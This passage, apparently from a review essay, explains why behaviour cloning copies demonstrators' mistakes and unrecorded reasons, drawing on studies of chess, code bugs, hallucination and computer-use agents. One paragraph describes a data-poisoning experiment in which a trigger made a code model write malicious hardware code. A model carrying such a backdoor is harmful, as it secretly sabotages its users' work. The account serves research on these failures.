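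The simulated mistakes were also the easiest kind to remove. They were random, so the most likely action was usually right, and "undo" always followed. A real clerk who doesn't notice a mistake carries on, and a model trained to copy him will learn to carry on too. The researchers compared their simulation with four people who did five examples each, and excluded one whose behaviour was very different. The other three corrected between 2.4% and 7.6% of their placements, compared with 6.6% for the simulated annotator. This supports the simulated correction rate, but it doesn't measure the mistakes that people fail to notice.

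The clone predicts the horizontal and vertical positions of a click separately, which could also cause errors when annotators do the same task in different ways. If half of the annotators clicked a button at the top left and the other half clicked one at the bottom right, a clone that sampled the two positions independently would send half of its clicks to the other two corners.

Both authors are affiliated with Visual Intuition, a company that develops data annotation models, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. They warn that cloning reproduces the annotators' biases and that wide use could spread one laboratory's peculiarities. They recommend recording several annotators and checking the results against known answers.

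### Chess models that beat the players they copied

Removing scattered mistakes can make a clone better than anyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this is possible and tested it on chess.

In their basic setting, k experts each supply an equal share of the examples in every situation. With unlimited data, training then finds the average of their policies:

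f̄ = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k) / k

This policy's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, so a clone that samples at temperature 1 can't outperform the best expert.

A low temperature changes this because it works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that a clone with a low enough temperature outperforms every expert if and only if always taking the most likely action would also outperform them all. They show that this condition holds for a single expert who makes only random mistakes. It also holds for a group in which each expert does well in one area and guesses elsewhere, as long as the test covers more than one area.

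Suppose three kinds of invoice are equally common, and each invoice needs one of ten expense codes. Three clerks each know the right code for a different kind and guess at random for the other two, so each clerk is right 40% of the time. In the pooled traces, the right code for any invoice appears 40% of the time and each wrong code about 7%. A clone that samples from these frequencies is right 40% of the time, like the clerks, but a clone that picks the most likely code is always right. However, if two of the three clerks believe in the same wrong code for train tickets, the second clone will pick that code for train tickets every time.

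In the chess experiments, the researchers trained models with 50 million parameters on Lichess games. Each model was trained only on games by players rated at or below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. It received the moves as text, without a picture of the board, the rules of chess or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, and they exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed it.

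Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000-cap model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. The gain came mostly from large improvements in a small share of positions, as one would expect if weaker players usually choose reasonable moves and lose games through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data were less diverse. They say a player rated 1000 is like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Moves in common positions did vary less in the data with higher caps, which fits this explanation. But the pattern rests on three models, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game because positions there hardly ever repeat.

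Even where the method works, it only removes errors. The researchers stress that they have no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert couldn't. The finance manager would do better to record several clerks who learned the job in different places, because clerks who trained under the same supervisor are more likely to share errors, and a vote among them won't remove the errors they share.

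### Code models that repeat old bugs

Software is useful for studying shared errors because programmers often fix a bug later and leave both versions on record. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 546 such bugs from open-source Java projects and had seven language models complete each faulty line from the code before it. On average, a model's line matched or resembled the corrected version in about 151 cases and the buggy version in about 149. GPT-4 completed 12% of these lines correctly, compared with 30% of ordinary lines.

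Of the buggy lines the models wrote, 44% were identical to the programmer's original mistake; for GPT-4o, it was 83%. In one case, a programmer needed to read the outlines of two shapes, p1 and p2, but wrote p1 both times, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

These figures don't prove that the models learned the bugs from their training data, because the lines may be hard enough that a model and a programmer make the same mistake independently. Guo and colleagues also judged each line by how closely its text matched the two recorded versions, without running the code, so they could misclassify a line that works but looks different. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

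A more recent study, *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), found that code models had a pronounced tendency to write bugs even though their training data contained fewer bugs than fixes overall. If a model reproduced the more common version of each line, it would write the fix. The study suggests that bugs often follow the patterns of frequent coding slips, so a buggy line can look natural to a model that has rarely or never seen that particular bug. If so, the model is following what is common across all similar code, not just across versions of the same line. A slip that is scattered within one project can be common enough across thousands of projects for the model to reproduce it.

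The models in that study favoured bugs at similar rates, which suggests that making them larger may not be enough. But the test may overstate the problem because it probably includes too few of the bugs that programmers fixed quickly.

Experiments that change the training data give stronger evidence that the data matter. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on code models, describes one in which researchers added malicious hardware code and a trigger to the training examples. When the trigger appeared later, the model wrote the malicious code. The review found ten papers that link insecure training examples to security weaknesses in generated code, though they range from experiments like this one to simple audits of training data.

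Models can also copy mistakes from the code they are working on, but the evidence is mixed. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) cites earlier findings that models reproduce defects from the code they are extending, and that instructions to ignore the defects only partly help. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, gave models either an insecure function or its repaired version as an example, and found that one insecure example did not generally make them reproduce its weakness. A single example is a weak test, though, since a large codebase may repeat the same bad pattern in dozens of files.

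### Weighting demonstrators

If some demonstrators are better than others, training can count their actions more heavily. Each recorded action gets a weight R(o, a), and training maximizes

Σ R(o, a) log π(a | o)

Plain cloning weights every action equally. Suppose a careful clerk makes mistakes 2% of the time, a careless one makes them 20% of the time, and each supplies half of the traces. A clone that samples its actions will make mistakes 11% of the time with equal weights, but only 3.8% of the time if the careful clerk's actions count nine times as much.

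It is hard to find out who is careful. Some methods estimate this from the traces by treating consistent actions as skilled ones. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey tested a simplified method of this kind on four simulated tasks. Judging by their figures, it did worse than plain cloning at driving across an intersection and balancing a pole, better at driving a racing car, and slightly better at moving a can with a robot arm. They acknowledge that the test may be unfair, because the original method requires a record of which demonstrator supplied each trace and their version did not use one. An accounts program normally records who is logged in, so the manager could supply that information.

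Another method, BCND, gives more weight to actions to which the clone already assigns high probability, which pushes the clone towards the most common behaviour. It did well when simulated demonstrators mostly gave the ideal action and occasionally a random one. Sagheb and Losey note that it doesn't perform well when most of the data isn't expert behaviour.

### Guessing what the person meant

Sagheb and Losey's own method, Counter-BC, assumes that the person may have meant to do something slightly different from what the trace contains. For each recorded action a, it considers the set C of all actions within a distance Δ of a. Training then minimizes

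−Σ Σ q(a′ | o) log π(a′ | o)

where the outer sum covers the recorded steps and the inner sum covers the actions a′ in C. Here q is the clone's own policy, rescaled so that its probabilities within C add up to 1. The loss is low whenever the clone confidently picks one action from C, even if the demonstrator picked another.

Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so with this extra freedom the clone tends to settle on a simple rule that passes near most of the recorded actions rather than fitting each one exactly. The method is the same as plain cloning when Δ is 0, but when Δ is very large it accepts any consistent rule, including one that ignores the demonstrations. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5 after rescaling the actions to a standard range, with larger values for less skilled demonstrators.

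Counter-BC improved on plain cloning by 10% at the intersection, 39% in pole balancing, 21% with the can and 2,370% in the racing game. The last figure is so large mostly because the plain clone drove badly. When simulated demonstrators made no errors, all the methods did about equally well, and Counter-BC's advantage generally grew as the researchers added noise.

They also asked 20 people to play air hockey by steering a robot arm with a joystick. The participants sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre. Policies trained with Counter-BC on the pooled recordings hit the puck more often and took less time per hit than policies trained with plain cloning, BCND or the weighting method.

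The method relies on nearby actions having similar effects. This is true of joystick movements but not always of actions on a screen, where the "approve" and "hold" buttons may be 20 pixels apart and an account number that differs by one digit may belong to a stranger. Sagheb and Losey advise using a smaller Δ or a different measure of distance in such cases. They also warn that if demonstrators have different goals, the clone will probably learn just one of them. If every participant hit the puck slightly to the left, the simplest rule near the data would reproduce that error.

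### What a filter can know

Engineers can also delete bad traces before training, which can help even though it leaves less data. *Bridging Generation and Training* mentions one study in which filtering improved a code model's performance with 10% fewer examples.

Deletion has a side effect, however. If Chandok and Park had removed every mistake from their traces along with its correction, the clone would have had no examples of "undo". Engineers can instead leave the wrong click in the history that the clone receives but omit it from the sum that training maximizes. The clone then learns how to recover from the mistake without learning to make it. (Some collections of computer-use data also keep the wrong steps.)

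The main objection to filtering is that it requires a standard of correctness, which the traces don't contain. Sagheb and Losey point out that labelling the quality of demonstrations takes either a known reward or a human expert who watches them. Filtering therefore requires someone to define a good result, a step that plain cloning avoids.

The objection is strongest when the errors are systematic. Traces contain some evidence of scattered slips. When the clerk clicks "undo", he labels his previous action as a mistake, and an action that departs from what he and others usually do is at least suspicious. But a clerk who makes a systematic error looks consistent and confident. If four clerks out of five pay credit notes as invoices, a filter that removes unusual behaviour will delete the traces of the one who handles them correctly. Systematic errors also make it harder to infer the clerk's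 goal, since a goal that explains his actions may explain his errors too.

People can get a standard from outside the traces without defining the whole task. In software, they can use later corrections. The same review describes an audit of a training corpus that found 19,944 files whose newer versions fix known security flaws, so engineers could replace the old versions. For invoices, the manager can use suppliers' complaints, bank records and the accounts department's own corrections, though these will miss errors that nobody has discovered.

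To find those, she has to check some invoices herself. Cases where the clerks disagree are a good place to look for slips and differences in skill, but she needs a random sample to find errors that all of them share. If a systematic error affects 2% of invoices and she can recognize it, checking 100 at random gives her about an 87% chance of finding at least one.

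## Reasons the demonstrator had and the trace does not record

Even if a clerk never makes a mistake, his traces may lack information that any clone would need to learn his job. In 100 of the 1,000 recorded cases, he phones the supplier about a changed account number and bases his decision on the answer. Suppose the calls show that 40 of these invoices are fraudulent, so he holds those 40 and approves the other 60. The supplier's answer is an unrecorded reason, because the clerk acted on it but the clone's inputs don't include it. Whether the invoice is forged is a hidden confounder, an unseen variable that affects both the action (whether the clerk approves the invoice) and the outcome (whether the money reaches a thief).

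Assume for now that neither the screen nor the length of the call distinguishes the 40 forged invoices from the 60 honest ones. The sum that training maximizes is then highest when the clone gives approval a probability of 0.6 in all 100 cases. A clone that samples from this probability approves about 60% of each group, so on average it pays 24 forged invoices and holds 24 honest ones. A clone that always takes the most likely action approves every invoice, so it holds no honest ones but pays all 40 forged ones.

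More traces only make the 60% estimate more precise. With 100 such cases, it is typically off from the clerk's long-run rate by about five percentage points, and with 10,000 by about half a point. The sampling clone still pays about 24 of every 40 forged invoices. A larger model doesn't help either, because nothing in the inputs distinguishes the forged invoices from the genuine ones. With the "processed" banner, by contrast, a clone would have learned to read the invoice if the traces had included enough slips.

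The clone that always takes the likeliest action pays 16 more forged invoices than the clone that samples, yet it has the lower error on held-out traces. If both clones copy all the clerk's other final decisions correctly, the first agrees with him on 960 of the 1,000 and the second on about 952, so an engineer who compared them on held-out traces would pick the worse clone.

A person who couldn't hear the calls might sensibly hold all 100 invoices and ask for help. If paying a forged invoice costs F and delaying an honest one costs D, approving everything costs 40F and holding everything costs 60D. Holding is cheaper if F is more than 1.5 times D, which is likely when paying a forged invoice means sending £8,400 to a thief. Cloning never learns this policy, because the clerk could hear the calls and didn't need to hold every invoice.

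### Which unrecorded reasons matter

Some unrecorded reasons are harmless, such as the tiredness that decides which invoice the clerk opens first. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out how to tell the harmless ones from the rest. Let Y be the outcome the overseer cares about, which the traces needn't record, and let do(π) mean that policy π takes over the action. The demonstrator's performance is imitable if the causal graph and the traces determine a policy π on the clone's inputs such that

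P(Y | do(π)) = P(Y)

in every model that fits the graph. The clone must produce good and bad outcomes exactly as often as the demonstrator did, whatever the strengths of the effects that the arrows stand for.

Their example of a graph where imitation fails uses drone footage of highway traffic. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front of the driver. She responds to both the traffic and the light, so the graph has arrows from each to her acceleration, and arrows from all three to how well the drive goes. In a simple version with yes-or-no variables, the light is on half the time whatever the traffic looks like, and the right acceleration depends on it. The driver always scores 1, while a clone that accelerates as often as she does in each traffic situation scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

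The graph passes if we remove the arrow from the light to the outcome. The driver still responds to the light, but the outcome now depends directly only on the traffic and her acceleration. A clone that accelerates as often as she did in each traffic situation reproduces each combination of traffic and acceleration at the recorded rate, so its outcomes also occur at the same rates as hers.

To apply the general test, engineers delete the arrows that leave the action and look for paths that still connect it to the outcome. Some set of the clone's inputs must block every such path. Zhang and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient. In the invoice case, the path runs from the clerk's decision back to the supplier's answer, then back to whether the invoice is forged, and then forward to who receives the money. Nothing on the screen blocks this path, but a note of the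 supplier's answer would. The clerk's tiredness passes the test because no arrow runs from it to who gets paid.

The result also confirms the premise about complete inputs, that cloning is valid when the clone sees everything that directly influenced the demonstrator's action. But the engineers have to supply the graph from their own knowledge of the task. They can't tell from the traces which graph is right, because the drone footage can look the same whether or not the tail light affects the outcome. The test is also strict, since it requires one recipe to work in every model with the same graph. Zhang and colleagues show that imitation is sometimes possible even when a graph fails this test, if the recorded frequencies narrow down the possible models enough.

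### Several decisions in a row

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extend the test to tasks with more than one action. Their first example is a single decision by a driver who hears car horns, which a self-driving system without a microphone can't. The positions of the surrounding cars fully determine whether a horn sounds in this example, so a system with front, rear and side cameras can work out what the driver heard and match her perfectly. Without the side camera, it succeeds half the time whatever policy it follows. A clone can therefore do without one of the demonstrator's senses if its other inputs provide the same information.

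With several actions, a clone can fail even if the causal graph passes the standard test for confounding in a sequence of decisions. One of their examples amounts to a game with two coins. The player makes two calls and wins if they differ when the second coin is heads or agree when it is tails. The demonstrator sees the first coin and calls it correctly. A screen then shows whether the two coins match, and he calls "tails" if they do and "heads" if they don't. He always wins this way, but his second call works only because his first matched the first coin. The clone sees the screen but never the first coin, so its first call is a guess, and it wins half the time no matter how it makes the second.

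A later action can also make an earlier failure harmless. Suppose the clerk sorts invoices into two trays according to office gossip about the suppliers, then reads each one to decide whether to pay it. A clone can't reproduce the sorting, but if its final decision depends on the invoice and not on the tray, the sorting has no effect on who gets paid. Kumor and colleagues' test therefore starts by replacing the demonstrator's last action with the clone's. It then checks the action before that in the altered graph, and continues back to the first. Timing also matters, because an input can block a path only if the clone receives it before acting.

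### Reasons the demonstrator saw and noise that nobody saw

A trace can also depend on things that neither the demonstrator nor the clone observed. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, treat both problems together. In their example, airline staff set profit margins using their knowledge of holidays and local events, which the dataset lacks. Operating costs that the staff don't know about at the time then shift the final price. The recorded action at step t is

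a(t) = expert's choice given s(t) and u(t), plus e(t)

where s is the recorded situation, u is what only the expert saw, and e is the noise. A good clone should estimate u from the history and act on it, but it should leave out e. Plain cloning from the history can't separate them. If costs stay high for several weeks, last week's high price predicts this week's, and the clone learns to add the surcharge as if the staff had chosen it.

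The remedy assumes that the noise is independent of anything more than k steps old. History from before that point carries information about the expert's situation but none about the current noise. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. The method trains the policy so that its errors average zero given this older history. In practice, one model learns to generate the most recent k steps from the older ones, and the policy then trains on the generated steps.

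Shao and colleagues trained on 40 simulated traces of 500 steps each. In the ticket task, plain cloning earned about as little as a random policy, with or without the history. An earlier method that removes the noise but ignores the expert's private knowledge did better, and their method did best. Its advantage over the earlier method shrank as k grew and was small at k = 20, because history from 20 steps back contained little information about current demand.

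Shao and colleagues also prove that the clone's loss is at most T² times the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as training improves, while the second measures how much of what the expert knew is missing from the history, and more data doesn't reduce it. If nothing before the phone call indicates whether an invoice is forged, the method can do no better than the 60% average. The proof also requires the noise to be added to the action, which works for a price but not for a choice between "approve" and "hold". They acknowledge that their assumptions often fail in healthcare, and that engineers generally can't verify k from the data.

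### Mistaking a guess for an expert's choice

Using the history to estimate what the expert knew carries a further risk, because once the clone is in control, the actions in the history are its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with the prize-or-frog problem. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert has been told which box contains the prize, so she always opens that one. The engineers record which box she opens and what she finds, but not what she was told.

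Call the location of the prize θ and the box opened a. Each location has probability ½. Someone who watches the expert open box 1 can conclude that the prize is in it. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) P(θ′)

where the sum runs over both locations θ′. The expert opens box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't, so P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1.

Now let a model trained on these traces choose the box. It doesn't know θ, so it gives each box a probability of ½ and picks one at random, say box 1. If it then updates as it would after watching the expert, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have become equally certain about box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. The model made the choice without knowing θ, so the choice was equally likely wherever the prize was,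 and its probability cancels out of Bayes' rule:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = ½

The predicted chance of finding the prize is 100% under the first calculation and 50% under the second.

Phone calls can produce the same delusion. Suppose the clerk's recorded calls last four minutes when the supplier confirms the new account and ten when he denies having sent it. In the traces, a four-minute call means the invoice is genuine. The clone can't hear the conversation, so it copies the recorded lengths and hangs up after four minutes in 60 of the 100 cases. It then approves each of those invoices with a probability near 1, although the chance that the invoice is genuine is still only 60%. It pays 24 forged invoices, as before. But if the manager has told the system to send her any decision with a probability below 90%, she no longer sees these invoices before they are paid.

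In longer tasks, the delusion can outweigh feedback. Ortega and colleagues describe a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose an agent pulls arm 3 by chance and gets nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's choice, the pull is six times as likely if arm 3 is best as if some other arm is. Getting nothing is only a third as likely if arm 3 is best. Together, these double the odds that arm 3 is best, so the probability rises from 20% to 33% after a failure. If the agent treats the pull as an intervention, only the missing payout counts as evidence, and the probability falls to about 8%.

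They ran each version three times for 20 rounds. Two of the three agents that treated their own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm, and one of these pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and won five times. All three agents that treated their pulls as interventions moved towards the best arm. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the results. An exact Bayesian calculation, with no error in learning, makes an agent that treats its pulls as evidence repeat itself, although from outside this looks like the copycat shortcut.

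Ortega and colleagues stress that this "is not a problem of data sparsity". A dataset with every possible sequence of actions and outcomes would still come from an expert who knew the answer. If the expert is available, engineers can prevent the delusion with a procedure like DAgger, as long as they leave the agent's own actions in the history. DAgger compensates for an imperfect model of the demonstrator, but here the expert's correction is needed however good the model is. If engineers have only recordings, they need assumptions about what the expert might have known. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem how to build such assumptions into training.

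### When feedback reveals the hidden fact

Sometimes a learner can discover the missing fact while it works. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study tasks in which one hidden fact stays fixed throughout. They show that a learner can eventually perform as well as the expert, on average over a long task, if the history comes to reveal what the expert knew and early mistakes can be repaired without much loss in performance. The learner must also train by practising the task, either with an expert who answers questions or by comparing its own runs with the expert's.

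Practice matters because it teaches the learner that the actions in its history may be mistaken. Plain cloning trains only on histories in which the expert chose every action. The proven upper limit on its average loss therefore includes the sum of its early errors, and in some tasks the loss is that large. For methods that include practice, the limit depends only on the errors that remain in the long run.

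Swamy and colleagues tested a version of the five-armed machine in which the feedback is sometimes false. If it is false half the time, it carries no information and no method can succeed. At every other setting, the learner that treated its own actions as interventions eventually matched the expert. The learner that treated its own actions as the expert's succeeded at some settings and failed at others, and a slight change in the error rates could change whether it succeeded. When the feedback was false 30% of the time and the expert erred 20% of the time, this second learner was still right only one time in five after 2,000 rounds.

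This learner became more reliable when the expert made more mistakes. The choice of an expert who rarely errs is strong evidence about which arm is correct, so a learner that mistakes its own first guess for the expert's choice needs a lot of feedback to overturn that guess.

They also tested two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. On one task, the learner was told at each moment whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and on the other it learned the target after 200 steps. Plain clones performed worse when given the last five steps. DAgger did not, and with the history it eventually predicted the expert's actions better.

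Some office tasks meet both conditions. The clerk may know that one supplier's website expects the month before the day. A clone that lacks this fact can enter the date one way, read the error message and try the other. Spotting the forged invoices meets neither condition. The clone learns about the fraud only when a real supplier complains, perhaps weeks later, after the thief has the money, and what it learns about one invoice reveals little about the next.

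Giving the clone the missing information later isn't always enough. In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) consider learners that can observe the hidden fact when they act, although the recordings omit it. Suppose the manager adds speech recognition, so the clone now receives the supplier's answer, but the old traces still contain only 60 approvals and 40 holds. If she knows that 60% of the recorded suppliers confirmed their new accounts, the only fixed rule that fits the traces is to approve when the supplier confirms. If she doesn't know the share, 60% of the suppliers might have denied sending the invoice, so the opposite rule fits just as well. A clone that followed the opposite rule would pay the forged invoices and hold the genuine ones.

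Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this can happen when the hidden fact affects how good an action is but not what happens next, and when the fact's frequency may have changed in an unknown way. In such cases, no one can tell the best policy from the worst using the traces alone. If the hidden fact instead affects only what happens next, any policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies is as good as the expert's, as long as every value of the fact occurs somewhere in the traces. Anyone who has heard of invoice fraud would reject the opposite rule, and a clone built on a large language model probably would too, but both would be relying on knowledge from outside the traces.

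### Confident writers and models that know less

Language models are trained to imitate writers who knew things that the text doesn't show. A biographer looks up the year her subject was born and writes it down, but the page doesn't record the search. A model that lacks the fact still learns that biographies state a birth year in the first sentence without hesitation.

Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, describes the general problem. If u is what the demonstrator knew and the clone can't observe, a perfect clone follows

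π(a | o) = Σ P(u | o) × P(demonstrator does a | o, u)

where the sum runs over the possible values of u. Sampling from this gives the same result as guessing u and then acting as a person would who had really observed it. The sampling clone in the accounts office in effect tosses a weighted coin to decide whether the supplier confirmed, then pays as confidently as the clerk did after hearing it.

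The clone also copies how often the demonstrator asks for help. If the clerk asks a colleague about 1% of invoices, so will the clone, even if it lacks the information to decide 10% of them. Gao's main worry is that nothing in the clone's behaviour indicates when it has filled a gap with a guess. Conversely, a clone that knows more than the demonstrator will keep asking questions it doesn't need answered. A difference in skill can cause either problem, even when both have the same information. For example, a clone that is worse than the demonstrator at mental arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely.

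Miscalibration here means a mismatch between how sure a statement sounds and how often it is true, which can occur even when the model's underlying probabilities are accurate. A model may correctly give ten birth years a 10% chance each, but whichever year it samples, the sentence will sound as sure as the biographer's and be wrong nine times in ten. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarizes a result that fits this distinction, in which Kalai and Vempala derived a minimum rate at which calibrated models must produce false statements about certain kinds of facts.

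Gao wrote about GPT-2 and GPT-3, but developers now train most models further with rewards. He expected such training to improve calibration only if the reward reflects what people want, because a consistently overconfident model would then get less reward. How training on human ratings affects calibration is still debated, according to the same 2026 paper.

### What fine-tuning experiments show

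Researchers have tested part of this argument on fine-tuning, the stage in which a trained model learns from example answers how to respond to questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each question many times, with different example prompts, to see which it could already answer. They called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of question-and-answer pairs with different shares of unknown facts.

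The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it answered other questions worse. Test accuracy followed a nearly straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model had learned to answer. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, accuracy on test questions that the model had originally answered reliably was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% at the best stopping point.

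This would be expected if training on unknown facts teaches a model to make things up, and Gekhman and colleagues cite Gao among those who proposed that explanation. But they measured whether the model lost facts it already had, while Gao's argument is about facts it never had.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman et al., 2026) reproduced the effect in newer models and tested the explanation directly. If the model is copying a habit of answering without knowledge, any unknown fact should do the same harm. The researchers taught models invented facts, some about names that resembled real ones and some about random codes. After learning that a fictional place called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Even a million facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting. The researchers conclude that a main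 cause is interference, in which new facts overwrite old ones that the model stores in a similar way.

Penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier predictions, a remedy for forgetting, also worked. It cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence for the cloning explanation, although the effect is well established. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so their experiments don't show what happens with facts the model never knew.

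Other work on that question supports Gao. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that when a fine-tuned model is given a question it can't answer, its response imitates the training responses for unknown facts. *PRISM* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which training on a single recorded answer can lead a model to confidently repeat what it hasn't reliably learned.

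Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Stick to What You Know*. They took 3,468 prompts with answers written by people and broke each answer into separate claims. For each factual claim, they asked the base model five questions, twice each, and kept the claim only if the model could recall it consistently. About 79% of the factual claims passed. A second model rewrote the answers without the claims that failed, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left. They then trained the base model on the edited answers, so the knowledge in the demonstrations roughly matched the model's own.

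| Qwen 3 4B, asked for 500 biographies | Trained on original answers | Trained on trimmed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Share of claims supported by evidence | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |

The refusals were almost all about people for whom the ordinary model invented facts. On a second test with more varied subjects, the supported share rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, but the model also refused some questions about well-known subjects. Becker and colleagues point out that the model improved by becoming more cautious, not more knowledgeable, and it gave half as many true facts about people as before. Some of the caution probably comes directly from the refusals in the rewritten answers. This is still consistent with Gao's argument, since a demonstrator who knew as little as the model would also have refused. In a separate comparison, Becker and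 colleagues varied only the share of known claims in the training data and again found that unknown claims increased hallucination.

The equivalent in the accounts office would be to replace the clerk's decision after each phone call with "ask the clerk". The clone would then refer all 100 invoices with changed account numbers to the clerk, including the 60 honest ones. Becker and colleagues could find the gaps by questioning the model about claims written in the answers, but the clerk's traces don't record what the supplier said. The engineers can therefore make this change only if someone tells them that the clerk was listening for something.

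## What changes when the reasons are recorded with the actions

The engineers can learn what the clerk listens for on the phone by recording what he says as well as what he clicks. If he mutters "they've confirmed the new account" before approving an invoice, the recording includes the supplier's answer, which his clicks don't show. Whether this helps a model trained to copy him depends partly on who supplies the reasons and when.

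A think-aloud reason is one the demonstrator gives while he acts. A recalled reason is one he gives afterwards, for example while watching the recording with an engineer. An invented reason is a plausible explanation that a language model writes for a step in the finished trace. Think-aloud and recalled reasons can both include facts that never appeared on the screen, although the demonstrator may have forgotten some of them by the time he is asked to recall them. An invented reason can include only what the model infers about the demonstrator from the trace and from its general knowledge of office work.

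### What a reason can add to a trace

Let r be the reason recorded at a step. A clone that learns reasons and actions together writes a reason first and then acts on it, so

π(a | o) = Σ π(r | o) × π(a | o, r)

where the sum runs over the reasons it might write. Training rewards the clone both for predicting the clerk's words and for predicting his action given those words.

Recording the reasons can help when the traces fit several rules. If every recorded bill was under £50,000, the clicks can't show whether the clerk's rule for phoning also covers larger bills. If he says "new account number, I'd better ring them" and never mentions the amount, that is evidence that it does. Strictly speaking, the ambiguity remains, because a clone could learn to write "new account number" only for bills under £50,000. But a clone built on a language model has already learned something about what those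 words mean, so it is unlikely to learn such an odd rule.

### Thought Cloning

Hu and Clune (2023) proposed in *Thought Cloning* that agents be trained on videos of people who talk while they work or play. Their experiment used a simulated world of nine connected rooms, where an agent follows written missions such as fetching a ball or unlocking a door. The demonstrator was a program that solves these missions by fixed rules. The researchers translated its internal state at each step into a short sentence, such as "open red door to explore", and so produced a million traces with thoughts attached. They also added random thoughts and actions to imitate the noise in real recordings.

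"Thought Cloning" describes a network in which one part writes a thought and another receives it and picks an action. The paper compares this thought clone with a plain clone and with a network of almost the same size that trained only on the actions. All three received the same observations during testing. The thought clone learned faster than the other two and succeeded more often on new layouts. Its lead over the plain clone grew as the missions became longer or more complicated than those in training.

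The thoughts also affected the actions. When the researchers replaced the clone's thoughts with the solver's, it completed almost every mission, even the hardest, so most of its failures came from bad plans rather than poor execution. In another test, they stopped the agent whenever it planned a forbidden action in its thoughts, which prevented nearly all such actions without retraining.

Training on recorded thoughts also introduces a new form of covariate shift. An early version of the clone trained only with the solver's correct thoughts, so it had no practice in abandoning a wrong one. In tests, it switched back and forth between bad plans without trying anything new. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the clone's own during training.

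The experiment is a best case for recorded reasons. Every step came with a sentence that, apart from the added noise, described the actual state that produced the action, whereas clerks don't explain their work so completely or accurately.

### OpenCUA's invented reasons

OpenCUA, the largest open project on recorded office work, uses invented reasons for the actions it records. It consists of tools, data and models for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard. For *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,625 tasks from people working on their own computers. Their tool records a video of the screen, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, which is the software's own description of the buttons and text on display. Each annotator also wrote an instruction describing the overall goal, but gave no reasons for individual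 steps.

A program then reduces thousands of small signals to an average of 18.6 steps per task and pairs each step with an earlier screenshot. For a click, it uses a screenshot from before the mouse started moving, because a pointer already resting on the right button would reveal where to click. This avoids the causal confusion that badly timed screenshots can produce.

Earlier projects asked annotators for traces without mistakes, but Wang and colleagues accept mistakes so that a model can learn to correct them. Training skips the wrong step, but the reasoning text for later steps can refer back to it.

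The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write this text. In one role, the model compares the screenshots before and after each action and explains whether the step was wrong, redundant or correct. In another, it receives the goal, the history and the recorded action, with a red mark where the annotator clicked, and then writes reasoning that leads to that action. In a third, it rewrites the annotator's goal if it is vague. Generating the text costs about $0.60 per task.

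Training on about 27,000 traces without the full recipe gave a success rate of only 4.4% on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks. The full recipe reached 18.5% with a similar number of traces, but it also changed how the model received its history and mixed in other kinds of data. Narrower comparisons isolate the effect of the text better:

| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
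| Long reasoning that reflects on errors, instead of short reasoning | 11.5% | 15.3% |
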